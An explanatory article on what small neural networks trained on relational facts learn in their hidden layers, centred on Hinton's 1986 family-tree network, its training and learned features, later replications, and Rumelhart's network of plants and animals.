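# What hidden-layer representations learned from relational data reveal about concept encoding

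## Relational facts, hidden layers and distributed representations

A neural network is a set of simple, connected processing units. Training changes the strengths of the connections until the network gives the right outputs for its inputs. Most networks have hidden layers, which are layers of units between input and output whose activity the task does not specify. The pattern of activity that an input produces in these layers is the network's *representation* of that input. Relational data are facts that link two things through a named relation, such as that Jennifer is Colin's aunt or that Berlin is the capital of Germany. Since the 1980s, researchers have trained small networks to complete such facts and then examined the representations of people, places and relations that the networks learned.

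The experiments in this section use toy tasks, small artificial problems whose full structure the experimenter knows. In two invented families of twelve people each, for example, the family trees determine every fact, so a researcher can compare a network's representations with them. No such reference exists for how a large language model should encode the concept of an aunt. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) reported the experiment that set the pattern, in which a network learned two such trees. Researchers in 2026 still use much the same design, with larger invented worlds and newer kinds of network.

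### Triples and queries

A relational fact is usually written as a *triple*, (entity 1, relation, entity 2). If $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of entities and $\mathcal{R}$ the set of relations, every such fact belongs to $\mathcal{E}\times\mathcal{R}\times\mathcal{E}$. *Neural Regression with Embeddings for Numerical Attribute Prediction in Knowledge Graphs* (2026) gives the example (Berlin, CapitalOf, Germany) and contrasts it with (Berlin, hasPopulation, 3,960,000), whose last term is a number and so not in $\mathcal{E}$.

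A *query* is a triple with the last term missing, such as (Colin, has-aunt, ?). In his later survey *Connectionist Learning Procedures* (1989), Hinton counted a network as "knowing" a triple if it can produce the third term from the first two, which is a narrow but testable criterion. Some queries have several right answers. Colin, for example, has two aunts, Jennifer and Margaret. Hinton therefore required the 1986 network to turn on the output units for all the correct people at once. The network could fill in only the last term. Hinton would have preferred one that could fill in any missing term, but it would have been larger and slower to train.

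Triples from a family tree depend on one another. In their course slides *Learning to predict the next word*, Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky point out that (Colin, has-father, James) and (Colin, has-mother, Victoria) together imply (James, has-wife, Victoria). A conventional program could store the rule that if $y$ is the mother of $x$ and $z$ is the husband of $y$, then $z$ is the father of $x$. A network stores connection strengths rather than explicit rules. To find out whether it has learned the regularity, experimenters keep some true facts, called held-out facts, out of training and query the network on them afterwards.

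The format has hardly changed since Hinton's experiment. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) uses small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Each fact is a sequence of a start marker, an entity, a relation and another entity. The vocabulary has 32,768 entities and 8,192 relations, compared with Hinton's 24 people and 12 relations. The test is still whether the network's top guess for a held-out fact is the right entity.

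### One-hot inputs

A network takes numbers as input, so each name has to become a list of numbers. The simplest way to do this is a *one-hot* input, which gives each person one input unit. To present Colin, the experimenter sets Colin's unit to 1 and the other 23 to 0. A separate group of units encodes relations in the same way.

Any two different one-hot vectors lie at distance $\sqrt{2}$ from each other and have a dot product of 0, so Colin's vector is as far from his sister Charlotte's as it is from that of Roberto, who belongs to the other family. Çöltekin (2026), in course slides on language processing, lists this among the problems with one-hot vectors, because the codes for "cat", "dog" and "book" carry no information about similarity. The same property is useful for studying what a network can learn from facts alone, because if Colin and Charlotte have similar representations inside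 the network, that similarity cannot have come from their input vectors.

In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) warned that an overly generous representation "may essentially solve the problem in advance". Hinton (1986) guarded against this by using one-hot inputs, which leave out physical cues such as size and hairiness that in real life reflect whether a person is male, as the family tree does. Hinton also thought this encoding less artificial than it looks, since simple words with similar meanings do not generally have similar forms. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) also uses arbitrary labels, "so any structure must be learned from the facts themselves".

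The network's design partly determines how it encodes concepts. Hinton's 1986 network had separate groups of input units for people and relations, so that distinction was built in. The experimenter also chooses the number of hidden units. The network had to encode 24 people in a layer of six units, so it could not give each person a separate unit.

### Units, weights and hidden layers

Each connection has a *weight*, a positive or negative number. A unit adds up the activity that reaches it, with each contribution multiplied by its weight, and passes the total through a fixed curve. In the networks of 1986 the total input to unit $j$ and its activity were

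$$x_j=\sum_i y_i\,w_{ji},\qquad y_j=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x_j}},$$

where $y_i$ is the activity of unit $i$ and $w_{ji}$ the weight from $i$ to $j$. The curve is the logistic function, and a unit that uses it is a *sigmoid unit*, after the curve's S shape. A total of 0 gives an activity of 0.5, a total of 2 gives about 0.88 and a total of −2 about 0.12, so the unit behaves like a soft switch. A bias, the weight on an extra input that is always 1, moves the point at which it switches. The weights hold what the network has learned for good, while the activities last only as long as the input does.

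If the input units fed the output units directly, the score for James as an answer would be the sum of a weight from the person in the query, a weight from the relation, and a bias. James is the right answer to (Charlotte, has-father, ?) and (Jennifer, has-brother, ?), so his scores for these queries must be high. His scores must be low for (Charlotte, has-brother, ?), where the answer is Colin, and (Jennifer, has-father, ?), where it is Andrew. But both pairs of scores use the same four weights, so they have the same total. No setting of the weights can make both scores in the first pair high and both in the second low. The answer depends on the combination of person and relation, so the network needs something between input and output that represents combinations.

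*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) defines the units in a *hidden layer* as those "whose actual or desired states are not specified by the task". The experimenter specifies the inputs and desired outputs, and training determines what the hidden units represent. Perceptrons, an earlier kind of network, also had units between input and output, but Rumelhart and colleagues did not count them as truly hidden because people fixed their input connections by hand.

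Such a network learns by *backpropagation*. The weights start at small random values, because two units with identical connections and weights would stay identical throughout training. A forward pass computes the output for each training case, and the error is half the sum of squared differences between actual and desired outputs, $E=\tfrac12\sum(y-d)^2$. A backward pass then computes how the error changes with each weight. For an output unit, this calculation starts from the difference between its actual and desired output. A hidden unit has no desired output, so the derivative of the error with respect to its activity is the sum of the derivatives for the total inputs of the units it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight. The derivative for a single weight is $\partial E/\partial w_{ji}=(\partial E/\partial x_j)\,y_i$, where $x_j$ is the total input to the receiving unit and $y_i$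 is the activity of the sending unit. Each weight then moves a small step against its derivative, $\Delta w=-\varepsilon\,\partial E/\partial w$, and the process repeats, often for hundreds of sweeps through the data. Rumelhart and colleagues did not think the brain learns this way.

When the input is a one-hot vector for Colin, only his input unit is active, so only the weights leading out of that unit affect the next layer. The one-hot vector therefore selects one row from a table of weights. That row is Colin's *embedding*, the learned vector that represents him as an input to the network. Hinton's network also passed the row through a sigmoid, but most later networks use it unchanged. In *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, the table has one row of 16 numbers for each entity and each relation.

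*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) tests whether a simple linear readout can recover an entity's attributes from its embedding. With embeddings frozen at their random starting values, the readout did no better than chance, and any memorising had to happen in the other weights. When the embeddings were free to change, they developed a structure that allowed the readout to recover the attributes.

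### Two theories of what a concept is

Hinton opened the 1986 paper with a long-standing dispute between two theories of meaning. The *structuralist* theory defines a concept entirely by its relations to other concepts, so knowing what an aunt is means knowing how aunts are related to parents, siblings and nieces. The *componential* theory defines a concept as a set of features, such as English, old and male for Christopher.

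A structuralist would build a network with one unit for each concept and represent relationships as connections between units, which is a *local representation*. A componential theorist would give each feature a unit, so that a concept is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many concepts. This is a *distributed representation*. In *Distributed Representations*, a chapter from the same period, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart grant that the local scheme is easier to understand and build, because its connections match the structure of the knowledge.

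Feature sets and single units joined by connections both have trouble with relational facts. Feature sets explain why some concepts resemble each other but, as Hinton complained, offer little help with structured reasoning, where concepts play different roles in one proposition. Single units joined by connections are hard to use for relations, despite seeming suited to them. A connection in a neural network is only a number, with no label to distinguish "has-aunt" from "has-uncle", and no single connection can represent a relation among three things, such as one lying between two others. Hinton and colleagues' course slides conclude that "both sides are wrong" to see a conflict, since a network can use patterns of features to implement a web of relations. Given Colin's features and those of "has-aunt", it can compute the features of the answer.

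Hinton pointed out in 1989 that whether a representation is local or distributed depends on what we describe it as representing, so the same unit in the same network can count as either. For example, a unit that is active for every old person and nobody else is part of a distributed code for people, because it helps to represent Christopher, Penelope and several others, but it is also a local code for the age "old".

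In this older literature, a *feature* is a property of an entity or relation, such as age or nationality, that one can read from its representation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, uses the word more broadly, for any geometric structure in a network's activity that corresponds to a concept people can interpret. It says that strengthening or suppressing the structure should change the network's behaviour accordingly. The meaning has widened partly because single units in large networks often respond to several unrelated things. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes superposition, in which a layer of $n$ units may represent many more than $n$ features, and classes it as a subtype of distributed representation. A feature therefore need not have its own unit, even in a small network.

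### What similar patterns buy, and who chose them

The main attraction of distributed codes was that a network would automatically generalize what it learned about one thing to similar things. In Hinton and colleagues' example, someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it a little more likely that gorillas do too.

Under the weight rule given earlier, a weight changes in proportion to the activity of the unit it comes from. Suppose five units represent apes. The first two are active for all apes, and the third, fourth and fifth only for chimpanzees, gorillas and gibbons respectively. A training step on the fact that chimpanzees like onions adds 0.1 to the weights from the three units active for chimpanzees to a "likes onions" unit. That unit's total input rises by 0.3 for chimpanzees and by 0.2 for gorillas, though the network has not been trained on any facts about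 gorillas. In general, the carry-over from one concept to another is proportional to the dot product of their patterns. One-hot codes allow no carry-over because the dot product of two different codes is 0.

Learning that gibbons dislike onions corrects the overgeneralisation. Reducing the weights from the gibbon's three active units by 0.1 returns the gorilla total to 0 and leaves chimpanzees with 0.1, all of it through the unit that only chimpanzees activate. The weights now link a liking for onions to chimpanzees rather than to apes in general, which matches the evidence. When items are unrelated, the same spillover is only interference. Giving them patterns with no overlap prevents it, but also prevents generalisation.

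Sensible generalisation depends entirely on the patterns chosen to represent the concepts, and this was the weakness of the early demonstrations. The onion fact generalises from chimpanzees to gorillas because somebody gave the two animals two units in common. Hinton wrote in 1986 that the many existing demonstrations of sensible generalisation had depended on an experimenter who chose suitably similar patterns for similar concepts. They showed that a network can exploit similarities, but only ones supplied by a person who already knew which concepts were alike. Others used random patterns, which avoids this objection but discards the similarities.

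Plaut and McClelland (2000) repeated this complaint in *Stipulating Versus Discovering Representations*, against a psychologist's proposal to assign one unit to each meaningful entity. They granted that such models could generalise, but only because of similarity already present in the patterns feeding those units, and the proposal did not explain where those patterns came from. Their counterexample was Hinton's family-tree network, which learned the kinship relations even though its inputs had no similarity structure.

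Hinton proposed setting aside whether a network really understands what "old" means, and instead listing the people for whom a hidden unit is active. Each unit then splits the 24 people into two groups. There are 8,388,607 ways to do that, and nearly all of them are useless for predicting who is whose aunt. A split by generation is useful because the father of a person in the middle generation always belongs to the oldest one. During training, the network has to find such splits using only the errors at the output.

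Correct answers on held-out facts showed, in Hinton's words, that the structure extracted by the network "agrees with the structure which we attribute to the domain". But Hinton admitted that he had no general theory of how a set of examples ought to generalise, against which to check either the network or the people judging it. A network might also reach the right answers using divisions that no person would recognise. Correct answers therefore leave open what the patterns a network learns for itself show about how it encodes concepts.

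## The 1986 family-tree network: its data, training and learned features

Hinton's family-tree network has only 576 connection weights, so a reader can follow a query through it from input to output. Because the two family trees it learned determine every correct answer, the reader can also compare the features Hinton found in its hidden units with the facts in those trees. Rumelhart and colleagues used the network as an example when they presented backpropagation in *Nature* in October 1986.

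### 112 triples and 104 queries

One of the two twelve-person families is English and the other Italian. In the English family, Christopher and Penelope have two children, Arthur and Victoria, and Andrew and Christine have two, James and Jennifer. Victoria and James marry and have Colin and Charlotte. The tree also includes Arthur's wife, Margaret, and Jennifer's husband, Charles, but not their parents. The Italian tree is *isomorphic* to the English one, meaning that replacing every English name with its Italian counterpart turns each true fact about the English family into a true fact about the Italian one. Roberto corresponds to Christopher, Maria to Penelope, and Alfonso and Sophia to Colin and Charlotte.

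Twelve relations connect the people. The table shows the number of facts in one family and includes a query only if it has at least one answer.

| Relation | Generation of the answer | Sex of the answer | Triples | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has-husband | same | male | 5 | 5 |
| has-wife | same | female | 5 | 5 |
| has-brother | same | male | 3 | 3 |
| has-sister | same | female | 3 | 3 |
| has-father | one older | male | 6 | 6 |
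| has-mother | one older | female | 6 | 6 |
| has-uncle | one older | male | 4 | 2 |
| has-aunt | one older | female | 4 | 2 |
| has-son | one younger | male | 6 | 6 |
| has-daughter | one younger | female | 6 | 6 |
| has-nephew | one younger | male | 4 | 4 |
| has-niece | one younger | female | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | | | **56** | **52** |

There are six has-father triples because only Arthur, Victoria, James, Jennifer, Colin and Charlotte have a father in the tree. Most relations give at most one answer per query, but has-uncle and has-aunt can give two. Colin and Charlotte have the same uncles, Arthur and Charles, and the same aunts, Margaret and Jennifer, so each of these two relations has four triples but only two queries. The two families together have 112 triples and 104 queries.

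Published accounts give the total as either 104 or 112. Hinton counted 104 "instances" of relationships, and Rumelhart and colleagues wrote of 104 possible triples, though 104 is the number of queries. Paccanaro and Hinton, in *Learning Distributed Representations of Relational Data using Linear Relational Embedding*, counted 112 triplets in the same trees. For the 1986 network the useful number is 104, because a query with two answers, such as (Colin, has-aunt, ?), is a single training case.

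The 24 people and 12 relations can be combined in 24 × 12 = 288 ways, according to the dataset's public record, *Kinship* (Hinton, 1986). Of these combinations, 184 have no answer. Some would need a person who isn't in the tree, such as (Christopher, has-father, ?), and others make no sense in these families, such as (Arthur, has-husband, ?). The network was not trained on any of the 184.

### From Colin to his aunts

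The network has five layers, and every connection runs upwards from one layer to the next. Of the 36 input units, 24 represent people and 12 represent relations. For (Colin, has-aunt, ?), only the units for Colin and has-aunt are active.

The 24 person units connect to a group of six hidden units through 24 × 6 = 144 weights, and the 12 relation units connect to a separate group of six through 12 × 6 = 72. The six weights from Colin's unit, together with any biases, determine his code in the first group, and another six weights determine the code for has-aunt in the second. The relation therefore has no effect on Colin's representation at this layer.

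The 12 units that hold the two codes all connect to each of the 12 units in a central layer, through another 144 weights. The central layer feeds six further units through 72 weights, and these six feed the 24 output units, one for each person, through the last 144 weights. For this query, the units for Margaret and Jennifer should turn on and the other 22 should stay off.

The output units get all their information about the answer from the six units in the layer just below them. Each output unit multiplies those six activities by its own weights and adds the results. Because the unit uses a sigmoid function, its activity is above 0.8 when this total is above $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ and below 0.2 when the total is below −1.39. The six activities for (Colin, has-aunt, ?) therefore have to give Margaret and Jennifer totals above 1.39 and everyone else totals below −1.39. For (Colin, has-mother,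 ?), only Victoria's total has to be above 1.39, with all the others below −1.39. The six weights into Victoria's output unit are separate from the six that encode her when she is the person in the query.

The narrow person layer alone does not force the network to find meaningful features, because six on/off units can form $2^6 = 64$ patterns, more than enough to give 24 people arbitrary codes. With arbitrary codes, however, the 12 central units would have to produce the right answers to 104 queries that had little in common. Codes that group people usefully make this easier, because one central unit can then help answer many queries.

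Hinton called the choice of layers "somewhat arbitrary". He wanted to show that at least one layered network could do the task, and did not claim that this one was the best.

### Training

Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 queries. The weights began at random values between −0.3 and +0.3. In each sweep the program ran all 100 queries through the network, added up the error derivatives for every weight, and only then changed the weights. At sweep $t$ the change in a weight was

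$$\Delta w(t) = -\varepsilon\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w(t)} + \alpha\,\Delta w(t-1).$$

The first term is the ordinary backpropagation step. The second adds a fraction $\alpha$ of the previous change, so that steps in a consistent direction build up. Hinton compared this to a ball bearing rolling down a surface through a thick liquid. He set $\varepsilon = 0.005$ and $\alpha = 0.5$ for the first 20 sweeps, and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.9$ afterwards. If a derivative stays constant, $\alpha = 0.9$ eventually makes each change ten times as large as the first term alone, because $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$.

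A sigmoid unit can reach an activity of exactly 1 only if its total input is infinite, so training towards targets of 1 and 0 makes the weights grow without limit. Hinton therefore treated any activity above 0.8 as perfect for a unit that should be on, and any below 0.2 as perfect for one that should be off. Outside those ranges, the error was the squared difference from 0.8 or 0.2. For example, Margaret's unit should be on for (Colin, has-aunt, ?), so an activity of 0.6 gave a difference of 0.2, and an activity of 0.85 gave no error.

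After each update he also shrank every weight by 0.2%, a procedure known as *weight decay*. A weight that does nothing to reduce the error loses about 95% of its starting size over 1,500 sweeps. A useful weight settles where the error derivative balances the shrinkage, so its final size indicates how much it helps. According to both 1986 papers, the purpose was to make the weights easier to interpret.

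Weight decay, which is equivalent to adding the sum of the squared weights to the error, also affects which codes the network learns. If two units split a job that one unit could do with a weight of $w$, each needs a weight of only $w/2$, and their squares add up to $w^2/2$ instead of $w^2$. Hinton noticed that pairs of units sometimes developed very similar weights for this reason. Two units may therefore encode the same feature only because of the training procedure.

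After 1,500 sweeps the network answered all 100 training queries correctly, with the output for every right answer above 0.8 and all other outputs below 0.2. Without weight decay, the error became negligible after 573 sweeps. *Kinship* gives a figure of 500 sweeps, which matches neither number. Hinton was not surprised that the network could fit its training examples. He wanted to know whether its codes made sense, whether it could answer the remaining queries, and whether it used the match between the two families.

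### What the units encoded

The weights from the input units show almost directly how the network encodes each person. Hinton drew the 24 weights into each unit as rectangles, white for positive and black for negative, with area showing magnitude. He put the English people in one row and each Italian directly below their English counterpart, so a unit that encoded both families the same way would show two matching rows.

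Unit 1 mainly separated the English from the Italians. Most of the other units gave each English person much the same weight as their Italian counterpart, so the codes for Christopher and Roberto differed mostly in one number out of six. According to *Analogies Emerge from Learning Dynamics in Neural Networks*, networks trained on similar tasks often share structure in this way, largely because of the learning process.

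Unit 2 encoded generation, with the oldest and youngest people at opposite ends of its range and the middle generation between them. This feature has three values, which a split into two groups cannot express. Hinton treated such splits as a useful idealisation and compared units with intermediate activities to fuzzy sets, which allow borderline members. Weight decay may have favoured the middle value, because a weight near zero incurs almost no penalty and, if the bias is also small, gives an activity near 0.5.

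Unit 6 encoded the branch of the family. Christopher and Penelope head one branch of the English tree, and Andrew and Christine the other.

No triple contains any of these features, such as Christopher being old or English. Nationality is implicit because no relation links the two families, and generation is implicit in how relations combine. Generation helps with prediction because each relation in the table above links people a fixed number of generations apart.

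None of the six person units encoded sex, which Hinton found surprising at first. He attributed it to the choice of relations. Each of the twelve fixes the sex of the answer, so the sex of the person in the query adds no information. For example, Colin and Charlotte have the same father, mother, uncles and aunts. Only Colin has a sister and only Charlotte has a brother, so the network could give the two children identical codes and still answer every training query correctly. Arthur and Victoria could also share a code, because they have the same parents and every other relation in the data applies to only one of them.

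Hinton expected the network to encode sex if it also had to learn a relation such as has-spouse. The answer to (Arthur, has-spouse, ?) is Margaret and the answer to (Victoria, has-spouse, ?) is James, so the network would have to distinguish the brother from the sister, and a unit for sex would do that. He offered this as a probable explanation and did not report training a network with has-spouse. If he was right, the person code reflects the questions the network has to answer about people, and it omits sex, an obvious property, because none of those questions require it.

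One of the six relation units encoded only the sex of the answer. It separated has-husband, has-brother, has-father, has-uncle, has-son and has-nephew from the six relations with female answers.

Hinton named three of the six person units and one of the six relation units. The named features do not fully identify a person. For example, the network has to distinguish Margaret from Victoria because they have different husbands. Both are English and of the middle generation, and Margaret married into the branch in which Victoria was born. Unless unit 6 gave Margaret a value of her own, the difference between them must lie in the units Hinton left unnamed.

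### Micro-inferences

The person and relation codes only describe the query. To explain how they could lead to an answer, Hinton introduced the *micro-inference*, in which a unit uses some features of the person and the relation to infer some features of the answer. In his example, a unit becomes active whenever the person is old and the relation requires the two people to be the same age. It then raises the activity of whatever represents "old" on the answer side.

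A sigmoid unit can do this with suitable weights. Suppose, for illustration, that one person unit has an activity of 1 for the oldest generation, 0.5 for the middle one and 0 for the youngest, and that one relation unit has an activity of 1 for relations within a generation and 0 for all others. A central unit receives input from each with a weight of 10 and has a bias of −17. The table shows how the central unit responds.

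| Query | Calculation | Total input | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Penelope, has-husband, ?) | 10 + 10 − 17 | 3 | 0.95 |
| (Victoria, has-husband, ?) | 5 + 10 − 17 | −2 | 0.12 |
| (Penelope, has-son, ?) | 10 + 0 − 17 | −7 | 0.001 |

The unit turns on only when both conditions hold. It would be used for four queries about the oldest generation in each family, two has-husband and two has-wife, or eight in all.

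Several such inferences together can identify one person. For (Penelope, has-husband, ?), there are 24 possible answers. Relations stay within a family, so the answer is English, which leaves 12. The answer is also in the oldest generation, which leaves Christopher, Penelope, Andrew and Christine. Spouses of that generation belong to the same branch, which leaves Christopher and Penelope. The relation requires a man, so the answer is Christopher. No step uses knowledge that applies only to Penelope. If Maria replaces Penelope, only the nationality changes, and the answer is Roberto. The network combines these inferences simultaneously, with each one raising or lowering the total inputs of the output units.

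To complete (Colin, has-aunt, ?), the network needs more than the answer's nationality, generation and sex. Those leave Margaret, Jennifer and Victoria, but Victoria is Colin's mother. The network must somehow rule her out and keep the other two, and none of the features Hinton named does this in an obvious way.

The network has 12 units in its central layer, far fewer than the 104 hidden units needed if each query had its own. It also generalises better. Hinton imagined a new person, Jane, about whom the network has learned just enough to represent her as old. Given a query for her husband, it should predict someone old, although it was not trained on any fact about her marriage. A randomly chosen code for Jane would not activate the right central units, so the existing inferences would not apply to her.

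Hinton compared the network's learning to the way scientists develop concepts. To state general laws, a chemist first has to group substances that look very different into acids, bases and salts. Finding the laws is much easier if these categories are given in advance. Otherwise, chemists can use rough categories to find rough laws, then use the exceptions to improve the categories. Training similarly adjusts the person codes and the central layer together. Hinton also saw a clear difference, since scientists would not accept a theory made up of a very large number of statistical "laws" whose predictions required heavy computation.

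Good codes would make micro-inferences possible, but the published evidence that this network makes them is indirect. Hinton displayed and interpreted only the weights of the person and relation groups. He did not identify a central unit that carried out a particular micro-inference, or switch off a unit to see which answers failed. The features he found are the kind that micro-inferences would need, but the network could also reach the right answers by combining those features in other ways.

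### Eight test answers

Hinton tested generalisation on the four queries he had kept out of training. He trained the network twice, from different random weights. It answered all four queries correctly after one run and three after the other. He counted an answer as correct only if every right output unit had an activity above 0.5 and every other output unit was below 0.5. The gap in activity between right and wrong units was smaller than for the training queries. Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that the network generalised correctly to the four queries, without mentioning the run that missed one.

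A lucky guess could hardly meet that standard, as Quinlan noted in 1990, because all 24 outputs have to be right at once. A method that relied on which inputs and outputs occur together would also fail. Suppose the experimenter holds back (Colin, has-father, James). In the remaining data, Colin appears with his mother, sister, aunts and uncles but never with James, so the method would learn that James is an unlikely answer to a question about Colin.

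In all four test cases the network also slightly activated the right person's counterpart in the other family. If the answer was Penelope, Maria's output unit would have been a little more active than it should be. This fits the reading of the person units, since the codes for an English person and their Italian counterpart differ mainly on unit 1 and should lead to similar patterns in later layers. This evidence is useful because it comes from the network's answers, not from anyone's interpretation of a diagram of weights.

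Seven correct answers out of eight are weak evidence of how often the network would succeed on other queries. Even if the eight were independent trials, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 47% to nearly 100%. They were not independent, because the two runs answered the same four queries. Hinton also did not explain how he chose the queries.

Quinlan ran a larger test on the same data with FOIL, a program that learns logical rules from examples. He trained it on 100 randomly chosen queries, tested it on the other four, and repeated this with 20 different random divisions. For each training query, FOIL received 24 statements, one per person, on whether that person was a right answer. It got 78 of the 80 test queries right under the same strict criterion, and each trial took 11 seconds on average. The result does not show that FOIL generalised better than the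 network, which made one error in eight answers. If the three errors had fallen at random among all 88 answers, at least one would have landed among the network's eight about a quarter of the time.

FOIL answered almost every held-out query, although it defines each relation in terms of the relations in its data and never invents a feature such as generation. Correct answers therefore don't show that a system has learned features like those Hinton found. The evidence for those features has to come from the network's codes.

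The test was also easy in one respect, because only four queries were held out and the remaining 100 left few gaps in either tree. Paccanaro and Hinton later wrote that the 1986 network had trouble generalising when many triples were missing from training, whereas their own model, which represents each relation as a matrix, could generally complete all 112 after training on 84.

They also argued that testing only on queries with answers is not enough, because in practice nobody knows beforehand which queries have one. The correct response to (Christopher, has-father, ?) is that the tree does not contain the answer. The 1986 network could have expressed this by keeping every output unit off, but it was not trained on the 184 queries that call for this response. Because it had no unit for sex, it could make errors on such queries. If Colin and Charlotte had the same code, the network would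 give the same answer to (Colin, has-brother, ?) as to (Charlotte, has-brother, ?), naming Colin as his own brother.

### Other runs of the same experiment

Hinton identified the published features by inspecting a single set of trained weights. He had used weight decay partly to make the weights easier to interpret. Training from different starting weights might produce other features, or the same features spread over different units. Several people have since trained similar networks on the task.

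cybertronai's *Family trees / kinship task*, a 2026 reproduction, trains a network with the original's layer sizes from ten different sets of random weights. After 10,000 sweeps, six of the ten networks answered all their training queries correctly, and the other four answered between 30% and 90%. On four held-out queries, chosen at random for each run, the average score was 1.9 and the highest was 3, which three runs reached. The page describes this as a faithful match for the 1986 result, but it gives the original score as 2 out of 4, when the two original runs scored 4 and 3.

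The facts in this reproduction also differ from the original ones. Both have 112 triples, but the reproduction has 100 queries and the original has 104. cybertronai attributes the difference to a choice about which uncles count as blood relatives, but the family tree printed on the page is a better explanation. In that tree, Colin's parents are Arthur and Margaret, and Margaret and Jennifer are both daughters of Andrew and Christine. James has no parents in the tree, whereas in the original he is Andrew and Christine's son and Colin's father.

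In the altered tree, has-son and has-brother together lose three triples per family, and has-daughter and has-sister together gain three. The total per family happens to stay at 56. Andrew and Christine now each have two daughters, so their has-daughter queries each have two answers, and the number of queries per family falls from 52 to 50. cybertronai trained on 96 of the 100 queries and held out the other four.

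The reproduction was also trained differently. It uses tanh hidden units, which range from −1 to 1, a softmax output that makes the 24 activities add up to 1, a different error measure and no weight decay. It counts an answer as correct if the most active output is any one of the right people, which is easier to satisfy than the original criterion. cybertronai made some of these changes because sigmoid hidden units failed to learn in its setup. The slope of a sigmoid is at most 0.25, so passing back through four such layers can shrink an error signal to $0.25^4 \approx 0.004$ of its size, before counting the effect of the weights. cybertronai leaves open how the 1986 network managed to train and suggests repeating the experiment with the original settings, which Hinton's paper gives in detail, including the change in $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$ after 20 sweeps.

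With so many differences, the average of 1.9 cannot show that the original score was a fluke. But the runs do show that a network with these layer sizes can fit all its training facts and still fail on held-out ones, and that the outcome varies with the starting weights. The original experiment's two runs could not have revealed much of this variation.

The run that cybertronai examined most closely fitted all 96 training queries and got three of the four held-out queries right. Its person units again reflected nationality, generation and branch, but in a different arrangement. Three of the six units separated the English from the Italians. Two encoded generation in opposite directions, one high for the grandparents and the other high for the grandchildren. Three separated the branches, and two of these also separated the nationalities. The branch units had a third level of activity for people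 who had married into the family.

Nationality and branch therefore no longer each had their own unit. The codes for an English person and an Italian counterpart also differed on at least three of the six units, whereas in the original network they differed mainly on one. Weight decay might explain part of the difference, since it discourages large weights that do little to reduce the error, but the reproduction changed too many other things to tell.

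In the same run, the network gave Maria instead of Francesca as Gina's mother. Both are Italian women of the oldest generation, but they head different branches of the family, so the network got nationality, sex and generation right and the branch wrong. A network that works out answers feature by feature would be expected to make this kind of error, although a single case cannot establish that it works this way.

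Another replication, jerryy33's *Learning by back-propagating*, found units for nationality and noisier ones for generation. Some of the remaining weights had no clear interpretation, and some units responded to several concepts. The code's notes do not mention a unit for branch or give a success rate over several runs. According to the notes, such small networks easily get stuck during training. Nationality and generation thus appear in all three of these networks, and branch in two. It is less certain that each feature will have its own unit, as in the original diagram.

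pkg.go.dev's *family_trees* (2023), one of a set of teaching simulations, runs a version of the task on a different kind of network. Its layers send activity down as well as up, and its learning rule combines error correction with strengthening connections between units that are active together. It learns much faster, in 20 to 50 sweeps. Queries with the same relation had similar patterns in its central layer. A plot of the main directions of variation separated relations by relative age along one axis and by sex along the other, though the exact picture depended on the starting weights. People were organised less systematically. According to the notes, the 1986 network's codes were neater because it had far fewer hidden units and was trained for a very long time.

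The simulation also makes it possible to examine the hidden layer before training, a check that the 1986 papers do not report. Much of the structure was already there with random weights, because any two queries about aunts activate the same relation unit and so produce similar patterns in the layers above. Similar patterns for similar queries in a central layer are therefore weak evidence of learning unless the untrained network's patterns are clearly different.

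This problem does not affect the person group in Hinton's network. That group receives no input about relations, and it gets no feedback from the layers above when the network answers a query. Its starting weights are independent random numbers, so any structure in the trained person codes must come from the error signals that reached those weights during training.

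## How training produces shared features

The facts in Hinton's family trees don't include anyone's generation or branch of the family, and each training query concerns only one person and one relation. To work out how the corrections from many separate queries add up to a general feature, researchers mostly turned to simpler relational facts about plants and animals, whose categories form a hierarchy. The mathematics of that case also helps explain how networks handle two matching families.

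### Rumelhart's network of living things

Around 1990, David Rumelhart built a network that takes an item and a relation as input and outputs properties. The eight items are a pine, an oak, a rose, a daisy, a robin, a canary, a sunfish and a salmon, and the four relations are *is a*, *is*, *can* and *has*. Given *canary* and *can*, the network should turn on the output units for grow, move, fly and sing. As in Hinton's network, the inputs are one-hot, and the item units feed their own small layer, here of eight units, before the relation has any effect. The pattern in that layer is the item's code.

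Rumelhart took the facts from a scheme that Ross Quillian had proposed in the 1960s for storing knowledge as a tree of categories. "Can fly" appears once in that tree, under birds, and the robin inherits it. Rumelhart's network has no link from robin to bird, but it learns similar codes for the robin and the canary. To test these codes, Rumelhart added an input unit for a sparrow and trained only the weights leading out of it, using only the sparrow's category names (bird, animal and living thing). When queried about what a sparrow can do and has, the network activated flying, wings and feathers, because the sparrow's code had come to resemble those of the robin and the canary.

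The psychologists Timothy Rogers and James McClelland recorded this network's item codes during training. After 50 sweeps through the data, all eight codes were still much alike. After 100, the plants had separated from the animals, but the oak's code was closer to the rose's than to the pine's. By 150 sweeps, the two trees were closest to each other, and so were the two flowers, the two birds and the two fish. Studies suggest that infants and young children also learn broad distinctions before fine ones.

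In Rogers and McClelland's explanation, all the codes are nearly the same at first, so a weight change that helps the network learn that the canary can move also helps with the robin, the salmon and the sunfish. A change that helps it learn that the canary can fly also helps with the robin but is wrong for the two fish, and training on the fish reverses it. Corrections therefore add up for properties that all the animals share and largely cancel out for properties that divide them. Once the birds and fish have slightly different codes, the corrections about flying stop cancelling out.

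How often a property occurs matters less than whether it occurs with others. In the training facts, three items are yellow (the canary, the daisy and the sunfish) and only two have wings, yet the network learned that the canary has wings well before it learned that it is yellow. Wings go with feathers, flying and the name "bird", so learning about any of these helps with the rest, while yellowness goes with no other property. Properties that every item has, such as growing, were the quickest to learn, but they did almost nothing to separate the codes because they pushed all of them in the same direction.

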